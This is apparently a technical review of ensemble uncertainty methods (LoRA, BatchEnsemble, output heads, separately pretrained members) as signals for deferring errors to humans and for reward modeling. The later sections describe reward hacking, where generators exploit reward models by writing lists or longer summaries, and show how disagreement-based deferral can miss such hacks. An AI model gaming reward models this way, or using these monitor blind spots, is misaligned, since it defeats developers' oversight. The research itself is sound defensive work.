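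If disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution once each is put on a suitable scale, these figures give a rough estimate of how many errors an operator would catch by reviewing the tenth of inputs with the most disagreement. The operator would catch about 20% of the worst tenth of errors at a rank correlation of 0.25 and about 25% at 0.36, compared with 10% by choosing inputs at random.

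The ensemble's pooled probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated against the human labels. This is possible because calibration concerns averages over many cases. If the two summaries appear in random order, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't indicate which comparisons it is more likely to get wrong.

### What the study left open

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared checkpoint caused the weak correlation between disagreement and error. In their view, staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with little data but also keeps the members similar. They had no ensemble of separately pretrained models to compare with, so their results don't isolate the cause. (A later experiment did vary the pretraining seed.) The weak correlation might also have come from the small size of the models or from something particular to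 judging summaries, the only task they tried.

The result is also limited because the test measures error against the oracle, a reward model, rather than against human judgments. Reward models trained on the full dataset agreed with human labels on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test comparisons. Such a model can still generate labels, but if pretraining had left the same gap in both the oracle and the ensemble, the test would not have counted it as error. The test could therefore have missed some of the mistakes that matter most for deferral.

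They also thought that thousands of members might be enough, since the correlation was still rising at 42. The formula given earlier for the noise in a sample variance suggests that adding members is less promising. The standard error falls from 100% of the expected value with 3 members to 22% with 42, so most of the noise is already gone. Thousands more members would remove the rest, but they would not create disagreement where all the members share an error.

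Active learning with ensembles has worked better since then. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of small output networks on one frozen language model to choose which pairs of responses a large language model should compare. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. But their best methods chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and did better than a method that chose the most uncertain pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence that disagreement predicts error.

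### Calibration and unfamiliarity are separate questions

Many favorable results for fine-tune ensembles concern calibration. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter et al., 2026) includes results for a 7-billion-parameter language model on school science questions. A five-member LoRA ensemble had an average gap of 9.0 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 13.4 for a single model. Its accuracy was also higher, at 86.0% compared with 84.7%. These benefits don't show that the ensemble was better at identifying its mistakes.

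An ensemble can rank its errors better while becoming less well calibrated. In the Pap smear study, the two-model ensemble was less well calibrated than the better of its members and not significantly more accurate. Yet it halved the AURC and raised the share of images it could classify before making any error from 18.3% to 72.8%. Its members used two different network designs, so this is not evidence about a fine-tune ensemble, but it shows why a deferral system needs a test of ranking. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by one number, fitted on held-out data. For a yes-or-no question, this changes the stated confidence but not the order of the inputs, so a system with the same review budget would defer the same cases.

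Other studies test whether uncertainty separates familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, fine-tuned five members from one language model on multiple-choice questions. Their AUROCs measure how well uncertainty separates one dataset from another, not how well it separates errors from correct answers. For an ensemble fine-tuned on science and mathematics questions, the AUROC was below 0.5, the reverse of what a test for unfamiliar data should give. Mutual information tended to be higher on new questions in those subjects than on the other datasets.

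Balabanov and Linander also plotted right and wrong answers separately, which is closer to testing whether an uncertainty measure is useful for deferral. When they fine-tuned an ensemble on common-sense questions and tested it on science and mathematics, a large fraction of the wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. The members were unsure in the same way, so a rule based on disagreement would have accepted those answers. A rule based on total entropy could have flagged many of them.

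### Recent tests on errors

Turkoglu and colleagues made a direct comparison for images by fine-tuning four classifiers from one pretrained model to recognize 100 kinds of object, then rejecting the most uncertain tenth of the 10,000 test images. Before any rejection, the pooled classifiers were 85.1% accurate, making 1,490 errors. Their accuracy figures imply the following counts.

| Rule for rejecting 1,000 images | Errors caught |
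|---|---|
| Random choice | about 150 |
| Highest mutual information | about 500 |
| Lowest pooled confidence | about 620 |

Disagreement in this fine-tuned ensemble caught over three times as many errors as chance, but the pool's confidence caught more. Confidence also had the better AURC over the whole curve, at 0.028 against 0.034 for mutual information. These figures come from a single run. Turkoglu and colleagues explain the gap this way: errors on familiar images have both aleatoric and epistemic causes, and mutual information is meant to capture only the epistemic ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports the same ranking for subjective text classification, where total entropy detected mistakes better than its epistemic part. Neither result settles which score is best for deferral, because a person may also make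 some of the extra errors caught.

The most direct test on a language model used one that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained five sets of LoRA weights for this model, differing only in their random seeds, and tested the ensemble on 196 questions from the data source used in training and 861 from another.

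| | Accuracy, familiar source | AURC, familiar source | Accuracy, new source | AURC, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 80.6% | 0.060 | 91.4% | 0.019 |
| Ensemble of five | 85.7% | 0.030 | 72.6% | 0.130 |

On the familiar source, the ensemble was better in both respects, although the images there overlapped with the training images. On the new source, it was much worse. One member's entropy detected that member's errors with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.751 for the ensemble. With the error rate held at 5%, the single member could answer 88.5% of the questions and the ensemble only 23.8%. A radiologist would have to review the rest, about 99 questions for the single member and 656 for the ensemble.

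The main problem here was that averaging the members with equal weight let the inaccurate ones degrade the ensemble, not that the members agreed too much. Their accuracy on the new source ranged from 52% to 92%. Because the ensemble's accuracy was 72.6%, even a perfect ranking would have given it an AURC of 0.042 and let it answer only 76% of the questions at a 5% error rate. The comparison also favors the single member, which was close to the best of the five. A developer who had seen only the familiar source would have had little reason to pick that member, since its accuracy there was near the bottom of the members' range. Sadanandan and Behzadan limit their conclusion to equally weighted ensembles under this one shift, and did not test selecting or weighting the members.

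Results for generated text are more encouraging. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) describes fine-tuned ensembles whose members differ only by small changes to shared weights. The ensembles' uncertainty was a good guide to statements unfaithful to the supplied text, but factual errors and out-of-distribution inputs remained difficult. Shared gaps in the members' knowledge could explain this, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

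*RewardUQ* (2026) returns to reward models and counts the cases in which a model is both confident and wrong, which are the errors that deferral would miss. Each method gives a range for each output's score, and a preference counts as confident when the two outputs' ranges do not overlap. The paper compares LoRA ensembles, ensembles of small output networks on a frozen model, and two methods without separately trained members. No method was consistently best. The starting checkpoint mattered a great deal. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. A developer may therefore gain more from a better checkpoint than from a different kind of ensemble, even though every member still shares that checkpoint.

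Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether disagreement among separately trained language models predicts reducible loss better than a single model's entropy does. They used a fixed reference model, usually a larger one, to stand in for the truth. Among the larger public models, disagreement gave the better ranking. Disagreement can therefore be a better guide than a single model's own uncertainty when the members have different training histories, an advantage that an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model gives up.

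## Cheaper ensembles that keep the shared checkpoint

A fine-tune ensemble avoids repeated pretraining but still needs a full copy of the model for each member. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that one copy of LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB on disk and takes about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor. Keeping five copies in memory is therefore often impossible. Several methods need less storage and memory because the members still share most of their weights after fine-tuning.

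Sharing weights saves memory. It saves computation only if the members also share intermediate results. Take one weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and an ensemble of five:

| Method | What each member trains | Weights stored for this matrix | Runs of the network per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The whole matrix | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Two thin matrices (16,000 weights) | 1,080,000 | 5 |
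| BatchEnsemble | Two lists of multipliers (2,000 weights) | 1,010,000 | 5 |
| Output heads on frozen features | Nothing here, only a final layer or small network | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With LoRA and BatchEnsemble, each member changes what the later layers receive, so the network has to run once per member. Output heads all use the same final features, so one run is enough for all of them.

### LoRA ensembles

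In a LoRA ensemble, member i uses the weight matrix

Wᵢ = W + α · BᵢAᵢ,

where W is the frozen pretrained matrix, α is a fixed scale, and Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the thin matrices that the member trains. Aᵢ starts at random values and Bᵢ at zero. Their product is then zero, so every member begins with the same adapted weights as the pretrained model. The members drift apart because their random values and data orders differ.

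Wang and colleagues trained about 6 million weights per member, which take 30 MB on disk and load in a tenth of a second. They fine-tuned five members on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Pooling the members' predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single member. It helped much more than leaving dropout on at test time, another lightweight way to get several predictions from one model. Adding members kept improving the ensemble up to 20, the largest size tested, though by less and less. On common-sense questions, varying either the starting values or the data order was enough to make pooling useful, and data order contributed more.

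Pooling the members may not help if they stay too close to the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that the gain could vanish when they strongly penalized departures from the pretrained model's outputs or stopped training very early. Such penalties are common in fine-tuning, so a developer who adds one to an existing ensemble should measure the members' disagreement again.

The ensembles could also be confidently wrong. After fine-tuning on 411 science and mathematics questions with four options each, the five-member ensemble answered only 41% of the test questions correctly, and its confidence missed its accuracy by 40 percentage points on average. If all of that gap was overconfidence, as the very high log loss suggests, the average confidence was about 81%. Even if the ensemble was completely certain of every correct answer, it must then have given its wrong answers an average probability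 of at least

(0.81 − 0.41) / 0.59 = 0.68.

A pool can be that confident in a wrong answer only if most of its members favor that answer, so a rule based on disagreement would have missed many of these errors. Ensembling alone did not prevent the high log loss, but very strong weight decay did. This decay pulls Bᵢ back toward zero.

### LoRA members compared with fully trained members

The strongest evidence for LoRA ensembles comes mostly from image classification. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Halbheer, Mühlematter and colleagues (2024) started from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and gave each of 16 members its own LoRA weights and a new output layer. They compared this ensemble with one of 16 fully fine-tuned members. On images of skin lesions, the LoRA ensemble was 88.0% accurate and the fully fine-tuned ensemble 85.8%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.7 percentage points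 for the LoRA ensemble and 10.5 for the fully fine-tuned one. The LoRA members also disagreed on labels more often. Their weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, while the fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights.

The LoRA ensemble was also much smaller, with 1.12 times as many weights as a single network, compared with 16 times for the fully trained ensemble. An epoch of training took half as long, and a prediction took 23 milliseconds instead of 74, because the hardware could process the members in parallel. But LoRA was slower for an audio classifier with eight members, where a prediction took 74 milliseconds, compared with 58 for running eight full models in turn.

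The baseline limits what these results show about diversity, because it shares a pretrained checkpoint with the LoRA ensemble. The fully trained ensemble, which Halbheer and colleagues call "explicit", was fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. Its members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed at the start only in their new output layers. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out in reply, the favorable result does not show how LoRA compares with separately pretrained members.

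Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured that difference in small language models. They froze each model after 62.5% of its training, then trained two sets of LoRA weights on the remaining text, with different starting values and data orders. The rank, which sets how many weights LoRA trains, ranged from 8 to half the model's width. The table gives each pair's spread as a share of the spread between two independently trained models.

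| Model size (parameters) | Two full-parameter branches | Two LoRA members, rank 8 | Two LoRA members, rank half the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 24.7% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 6.3 million | 28.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| 21 million | 30.7% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| 50 million | 31.8% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| 170 million | 38.3% | 10.2% | 17.9% |

The LoRA pairs kept 9% to 18% of the independent spread, a quarter to a half of what full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint kept. Raising the rank to half the width increased the spread in the larger models, but never to half that of the full-parameter branches.

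The LoRA members also made worse predictions. For the smallest model in the table, pooling two of them lowered the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte, but the pool's loss was still 0.015 to 0.036 bits per byte higher than a single full-parameter branch's. So the LoRA pair had more error, and less of it showed up as disagreement. The experiment had only one pair per setting, and the LoRA and full-parameter runs used different optimizer settings, so the low rank may not be the only cause.

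The reply about the baseline doesn't resolve the conflict between the two studies, which both compared LoRA with full training from one shared checkpoint and got opposite results. The tasks may explain this. The image classifiers learned a new task with new output layers, and their LoRA matrices started from fairly large random values. The language models continued their old task with the output layer frozen.

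The accuracy tests in *LoRA-Ensemble* also suggest that its result on diversity is less general than it appears. Halbheer and colleagues measured disagreement directly only on the skin lesions, but they report squared error for single networks and ensembles on four tasks. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, subtracting the ensemble's squared error from a typical member's estimates the variance between members.

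| Task | Accuracy, fully trained | Accuracy, LoRA | Estimated variance, fully trained | Estimated variance, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 94.1% | 95.9% | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 79.8% | 82.5% | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| Skin lesions | 85.8% | 88.0% | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Environmental sounds | 91.3% | 91.1% | 0.031 | 0.048 |

By this estimate, the LoRA members varied more than the fully trained networks on skin lesions and sounds, but only about half as much on the 10-class photographs and less than half on the 100-class ones. Part of the difference on photographs may come from overconfidence, because the fully trained networks gave more extreme probabilities there, which increases the variance whenever two of them favor different answers. Still, a developer can't assume that LoRA members will disagree more than fully trained ones.

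LoRA's advantage in calibration is easy to remove. On the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling reduced the fully trained ensemble's calibration gap from 10.0 to 1.9 percentage points, against LoRA's best value of 1.8. LoRA remained more accurate on those photographs, but its advantage in accuracy depended on the pretrained network. With two smaller networks, the fully trained ensembles classified skin lesions more accurately than the LoRA ensembles, at 90.4% against 88.9% with one network and 91.5% against 90.4% with the other. All four of these ensembles beat the 88.0% that LoRA reached with the larger network. The smaller networks also divided the images into finer patches, so size may not be the reason. LoRA seems to help most where full fine-tuning works badly.

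### Several output heads on frozen features

An output head is the final layer or small network that turns a model's features into a prediction. Training several heads on one frozen model takes the least compute, because the large model runs only once per input and each head adds very little. Melikidze and colleagues used such an ensemble to choose which responses to compare.

If the frozen features that the heads share do not separate deleting a temporary folder from deleting a backup, no head can learn the difference. A LoRA member could still learn it from suitable fine-tuning examples.

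Fitting a head made of a single linear layer to fixed features under log loss is a convex problem, so there are no separate local minima for different runs to settle in. With weight decay, there is exactly one best solution. If all the heads see the same data and train for long enough, they reach that solution whatever their seeds, and their disagreement shrinks to zero on every input. Any disagreement before then reflects unfinished training rather than missing knowledge. Lasting disagreement needs another source, such as a different sample of the data for each head, or a hidden layer that makes the problem non-convex.

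Wang and colleagues tested linear heads that all started from the pretrained output weights. The pooled heads were less accurate than the LoRA ensemble on all six sets of questions, scoring 52% against 83% on common-sense questions and 32% against 41% on science and mathematics. They suggest that a linear layer was too inflexible to adapt the model to these tasks. But the heads were often less overconfident. On science and mathematics, their log loss was 1.72 nats, compared with 4.04 for the LoRA ensemble. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration but not disagreement, so their comparison doesn't show how well such heads would work for deferral.

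Heads do better when the frozen features already suit the task, as with the preference-trained checkpoint in *RewardUQ*. Heads may be accurate enough for a developer with such a checkpoint, but the source of their disagreement still needs attention.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble gives each member two lists of multipliers, one for the rows of a weight matrix and one for its columns. The member's weights are

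Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. This is the same as rescaling each input to the layer by sᵢ, applying the shared matrix W, and rescaling each output by rᵢ. A member can strengthen or weaken the signals passing through a layer, but it can't freely choose how the layer combines them. Training adjusts W as well as the multipliers.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared four-member BatchEnsembles with single networks and four-member deep ensembles, all trained from scratch to recognize ten kinds of object.

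| Test images | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, BatchEnsemble | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Mutual information, BatchEnsemble | Mutual information, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Heavily corrupted photographs | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| House numbers | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as one network, and its members disagreed about a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's. A single network with dropout left on at test time produced roughly ten times as much disagreement as BatchEnsemble. When Zamyatin and colleagues used confidence to separate the house numbers from the familiar photographs, the AUROC was 0.888 for BatchEnsemble, 0.893 for one network and 0.924 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members almost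 never chose different labels, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

BatchEnsemble mostly saved memory. It had 11.2 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble. Training still took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network, because every member had to process all the data.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. This limit can't be the full explanation, because low-rank LoRA has it too, and LoRA members sometimes vary a good deal.

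Even low disagreement can rank errors correctly, and BatchEnsemble's mutual information rose about fivefold between the familiar photographs and the house numbers. But Zamyatin and colleagues did not test how well this disagreement ranks errors, and they did not use transformers or pretrained checkpoints. BatchEnsemble's developers had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. The similar ensembles of language models in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* also gave a useful signal for unfaithful statements. The findings on images are a reason to test a BatchEnsemble before relying on it, but they don't prove that it always fails.

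### Attempts to push the members apart

The simplest way to make members from one checkpoint less alike is to add random noise to each member's pretrained weights before fine-tuning. Halbheer and colleagues tried several noise strengths and varied the number of layers they added noise to. None of the noisy ensembles clearly beat the ordinary one, whose members initially differed only in their output layers.

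#### Exploring the basin

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to move the members further apart by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They began with snapshot ensembles, an existing method in which a single training run repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves a member at the end of each cycle. With each cycle, the network moved further from the checkpoint. It still fit the training images, but its accuracy on test images fell. Test accuracy fell most when the learning rate was high enough to push the network out of the basin it shared with the checkpoint, and adding more of these members eventually made the ensemble worse.

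They think training outside the basin loses the benefit of pretraining because the network trains only on the new task, and nothing preserves what it learned before. They leave open whether another method could move out of the basin without losing that benefit.

Their alternative, StarSSE, keeps every member near the first one. The developer fine-tunes one model as usual, then trains each remaining member starting from that model, with a learning rate that begins fairly high and then falls. The members spread out from the first model like the rays of a star. StarSSE takes as many training runs as an ordinary fine-tuned ensemble.

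With five members, StarSSE recovered part of the accuracy gap between ordinary fine-tune ensembles and ensembles of separately pretrained members. It recovered 56% of the gap on the 100-class object task and 81% on the scene task when pretraining used labeled images, and 39% and 47% when pretraining used no labels. On an easier 10-class task with labeled pretraining, StarSSE was slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble. StarSSE branches even later than ordinary fine-tuning, yet its members are more varied. The branching experiments kept the learning rates matched, and StarSSE shows that what happens after the branching point also matters.

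But on corrupted images, StarSSE was less accurate than the ordinary fine-tune ensemble. This is a serious weakness for deferral, which matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging the weights of the StarSSE members into one network gave the best accuracy on corrupted images of any method that used a single checkpoint, but one network has no members whose disagreement could signal uncertainty.

#### Removing different weights

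Kobayashi and colleagues gave each member a different part of the pretrained network. They fine-tuned BERT, set the 10% of weights with the smallest values to zero, and reset the others to their pretrained values. They repeated this until 30% of the weights were zero, then fine-tuned the rest. Each member therefore takes about four rounds of fine-tuning instead of one. In one version, a random penalty during the earlier rounds pushed a different set of weights toward zero for each member.

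On paraphrase recognition, pooling five of these randomly varied members raised the score by 1.52 points to 85.05, while pooling ordinary members raised it by 0.86 points to 84.34. The pruned members' predictions also varied more on all five measures that Kobayashi and colleagues used. The pruned ensemble beat the ordinary one even without the random penalty, when different seeds removed almost exactly the same weights.

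The method often failed on four other tasks, where the pruned networks were less accurate than the full ones. On movie reviews, with 20% of the weights removed, pooling still improved accuracy more for the pruned networks (0.81 points against 0.55). But they were less accurate individually, so the two ensembles were almost equally accurate, at 91.90 and 91.93.

#### Rewarding disagreement

A developer can also reward disagreement directly during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with the late-branching language models. One member continued training normally, while the other minimized

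its own log loss − 2λ · (spread between the two members),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. At λ = 1, this is equivalent to training the second member to minimize the loss of the pool. The table gives the results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte.

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late branch, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
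| λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The strongest reward nearly tripled the spread, to two thirds of the independent pair's, but hardly changed the pooled loss. Since the average member loss is the pooled loss plus the spread, almost all the new disagreement came from new mistakes, and the members' shared error remained. Independent training gave more spread without making the members worse.

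Three larger models gave similar results. Across the four sizes, the reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, and worse members offset 93% to 106% of the increase. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of log probabilities, the reward made the pool worse at every size. They conclude that the penalty is pointless. That is convincing for prediction but less certain for deferral, because the new disagreement might still fall mostly on inputs where the original model was wrong, which average losses can't reveal. A developer who uses such a reward would have to test the ranking of errors, because a larger spread doesn't show that the reward worked.

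### When a cheap ensemble is defensible

A low-compute ensemble is easiest to justify for improving accuracy or calibration, since a developer can measure both directly. LoRA is the best supported of these methods for that use. For deferral, a low-compute ensemble makes sense when the likely errors come from fine-tuning. For example, if a safety classifier is fine-tuned on only a few hundred labeled commands, ensemble members may draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and their disagreement can show where more labels or a human decision would help. Such an ensemble makes much less sense as the only protection against gaps in what the checkpoint learned, such as a kind of system that pretraining barely covered.

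The ranking test from the previous section could rule it out if run on labeled inputs of the unfamiliar kind. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 commands from a system that was absent from the fine-tuning data. If disagreement ranks the ensemble's errors on these commands no better than chance, or no better than one member's entropy does, it has failed as a signal for deferral.

The developer should also count the errors on which every member is confident of the same wrong answer. If there are 40 of them, about 2% of such commands would be confident mistakes that no practical threshold on disagreement would stop. If that rate is too high for the task, this ensemble is not an adequate safeguard, even if its average disagreement looks high enough.

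## Pretraining members separately

All the methods that need less compute leave the members sharing one pretraining run, and so the same gaps from that run. To avoid this, a developer has to pretrain several times. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did so for reward models in *Helping or Herding?* and compared pretrain ensembles with fine-tune ensembles on the same tasks. Gleave and Irving lacked this comparison when they blamed the shared checkpoint for their weak results.

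### Best-of-n selection and reward hacking

The experiments use reward models to improve the outputs of a second language model, the generator. The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

The winning output is probably better than average, but its score from the reward model is probably too high. Suppose a score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, with variances q and v. On average, error then accounts for a share v/(q + v) of the winner's lead in score over a typical output, or half the lead if q and v are equal.

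Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it changes the generator, which can drift toward outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model is more likely to make large errors on those outputs. Reward hacking occurs when the generator gets high scores in ways that people would not endorse. Developers usually limit it with a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behavior.

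By the earlier formula, averaging five reward models reduces the error variance from v to v(r + (1 − r)/5), where r is the correlation between their errors. The expected gain in true quality from best-of-n selection is then proportional to

q / √(q + v(r + (1 − r)/5)).

With q = v = 1, five members give a gain 2% larger than a single reward model's if the correlation r between their errors is 0.9, and 12% larger if r is 0.5. So separate pretraining should lead to better choices if it makes errors less correlated.

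### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed for each run determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. No run covered the whole corpus, so the five models of each size were trained on different documents from the same source, which added a little variety in data to the variety in initial weights.

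They then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, to judge an assistant's replies in a conversation, and to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Every ensemble had five members, either all from one pretraining run or one from each of the five runs.

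Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero, so that all the reward models would have the same zero point.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy in predicting human preferences between Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and model sizes. A developer using an ordinary test set would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

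### Differences on new outputs

The models differed much more when they chose among new outputs from the generator. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same output.

| Task | Model size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 1.6% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1.6% |
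| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 54.8% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 50.6% | 32.4% | 3.1% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

Sharing a pretraining run made agreement more likely in every row, but the effect was smaller in larger models. It fell from 29 percentage points to 17 on summaries, and from 23 to 12 on replies. This was mostly because larger models with a shared run agreed less often. The result fits the branching experiment, where the largest language model kept the most spread after a late branching point. Three sizes are too few to show whether the effect would keep shrinking in much larger models.

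Two models can also choose different winners because several outputs are almost equally good, so it helps to compare their scores too. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winner an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run gave the winner 2.63, and models from different runs gave it 2.35.

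Models from other pretraining runs therefore scored the winner 0.53 lower, while models from the same run scored it only 0.25 lower. A model from the same run thus revealed 47% as much overrating as a model from a different run. The figure was 29% at 770 million parameters and 27% at 220 million. These percentages probably overstate how well the fine-tune ensemble detects overrating, because models from different runs may also overrate the winner.

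Eisenstein and colleagues also measured agreement between reward models while reinforcement learning changed the generator. At regular intervals, they sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty on drift was weak, and models from different pretraining runs agreed less than models from the same run. Disagreement therefore rose as the outputs became less familiar, which is what a deferral signal requires.

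### How much the choices improved

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model to judge the chosen outputs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this model scored the chosen output above an ordinary output from the original generator. Each ensemble below averages its members' scores.

| Task | Model size | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
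| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

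The pretrain ensemble was best in every row. At the largest size, it improved summaries by 4.7 points and replies by 3.7, while the fine-tune ensemble improved them by 2.0 and 2.6. A developer who can't afford repeated pretraining would still get a good part of the benefit on these tasks from a fine-tune ensemble.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, a general Google language model that was not trained on those data, compare the outputs chosen by the largest reward models. Single reward models were again clearly worse than ensembles. The pretrain ensemble's advantage over the fine-tune ensemble was statistically significant on summaries but not on replies.

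Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the reward models. The next table shows the T5 judge's average score for assistant replies after training with 220-million-parameter reward models. The weaker penalty was half as strong as the other and let the generator drift further.

| Reward used in training | Judge's score, stronger penalty | Judge's score, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
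| Fine-tune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty led to reward hacking in all three cases, and the pretrain ensemble limited the damage best. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised all three scores, and the fine-tune and pretrain ensembles ended close together, at 2.48 and 2.55. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge. Evidently, a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can miss some of their mistakes.

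Separate pretraining made little difference on the factuality task, where both kinds of ensemble improved only slightly on a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the generator to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, which make few claims that could be false.

### Mistakes that separate pretraining did not cure

Eisenstein and colleagues used the 770-million-parameter reward models to train generators against the pretrain ensemble and against each of its members. They compared the generators' outputs before and after reinforcement learning and found five patterns, one of which was short summaries.

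About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data had a list format. The share was the same for preferred and rejected replies, which does not suggest that people wanted more lists. After training, roughly 50% of the generator's replies had a list format, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Averaging five separately pretrained members therefore did not remove the tendency to write lists.

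Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. On the factuality task, summaries from all the members became shorter and vaguer, with fewer numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to reinforcement learning, which can push the generator's outputs far from the boundary between better and worse outputs, into regions where every member extrapolates the same trend. Ensembles tend to give useful uncertainty estimates near that boundary, where the training data constrain the members only loosely.

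To see how this affects disagreement, suppose that three reward models have all learned that longer summaries are better, and that their scores rise by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for each unit of extra length. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that the longer summary beats the original is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the longer summary's score minus the original's.

| Extra length | Score differences | Standard deviation of scores | Mean minus standard deviation | Probabilities that longer is better | Standard deviation of probabilities |
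|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.080 |
| 6 units | 3.0, 6.0, 9.0 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.022 |

As the summary grows, the members' estimates of how much better it is spread further apart, but the probability each gives that it is better approaches 1. Disagreement measured on probabilities falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, so a deferral rule based on it would become less likely to stop the system as the hack got worse. Like these probabilities, differences in score between two outputs don't depend on a model's zero point, but their standard deviation rises here. A developer who uses reward models should probably monitor disagreement on both measures. Even so, the mean minus the standard deviation still rises with length, so a penalty of that size would not stop the generator from writing longer and longer summaries.

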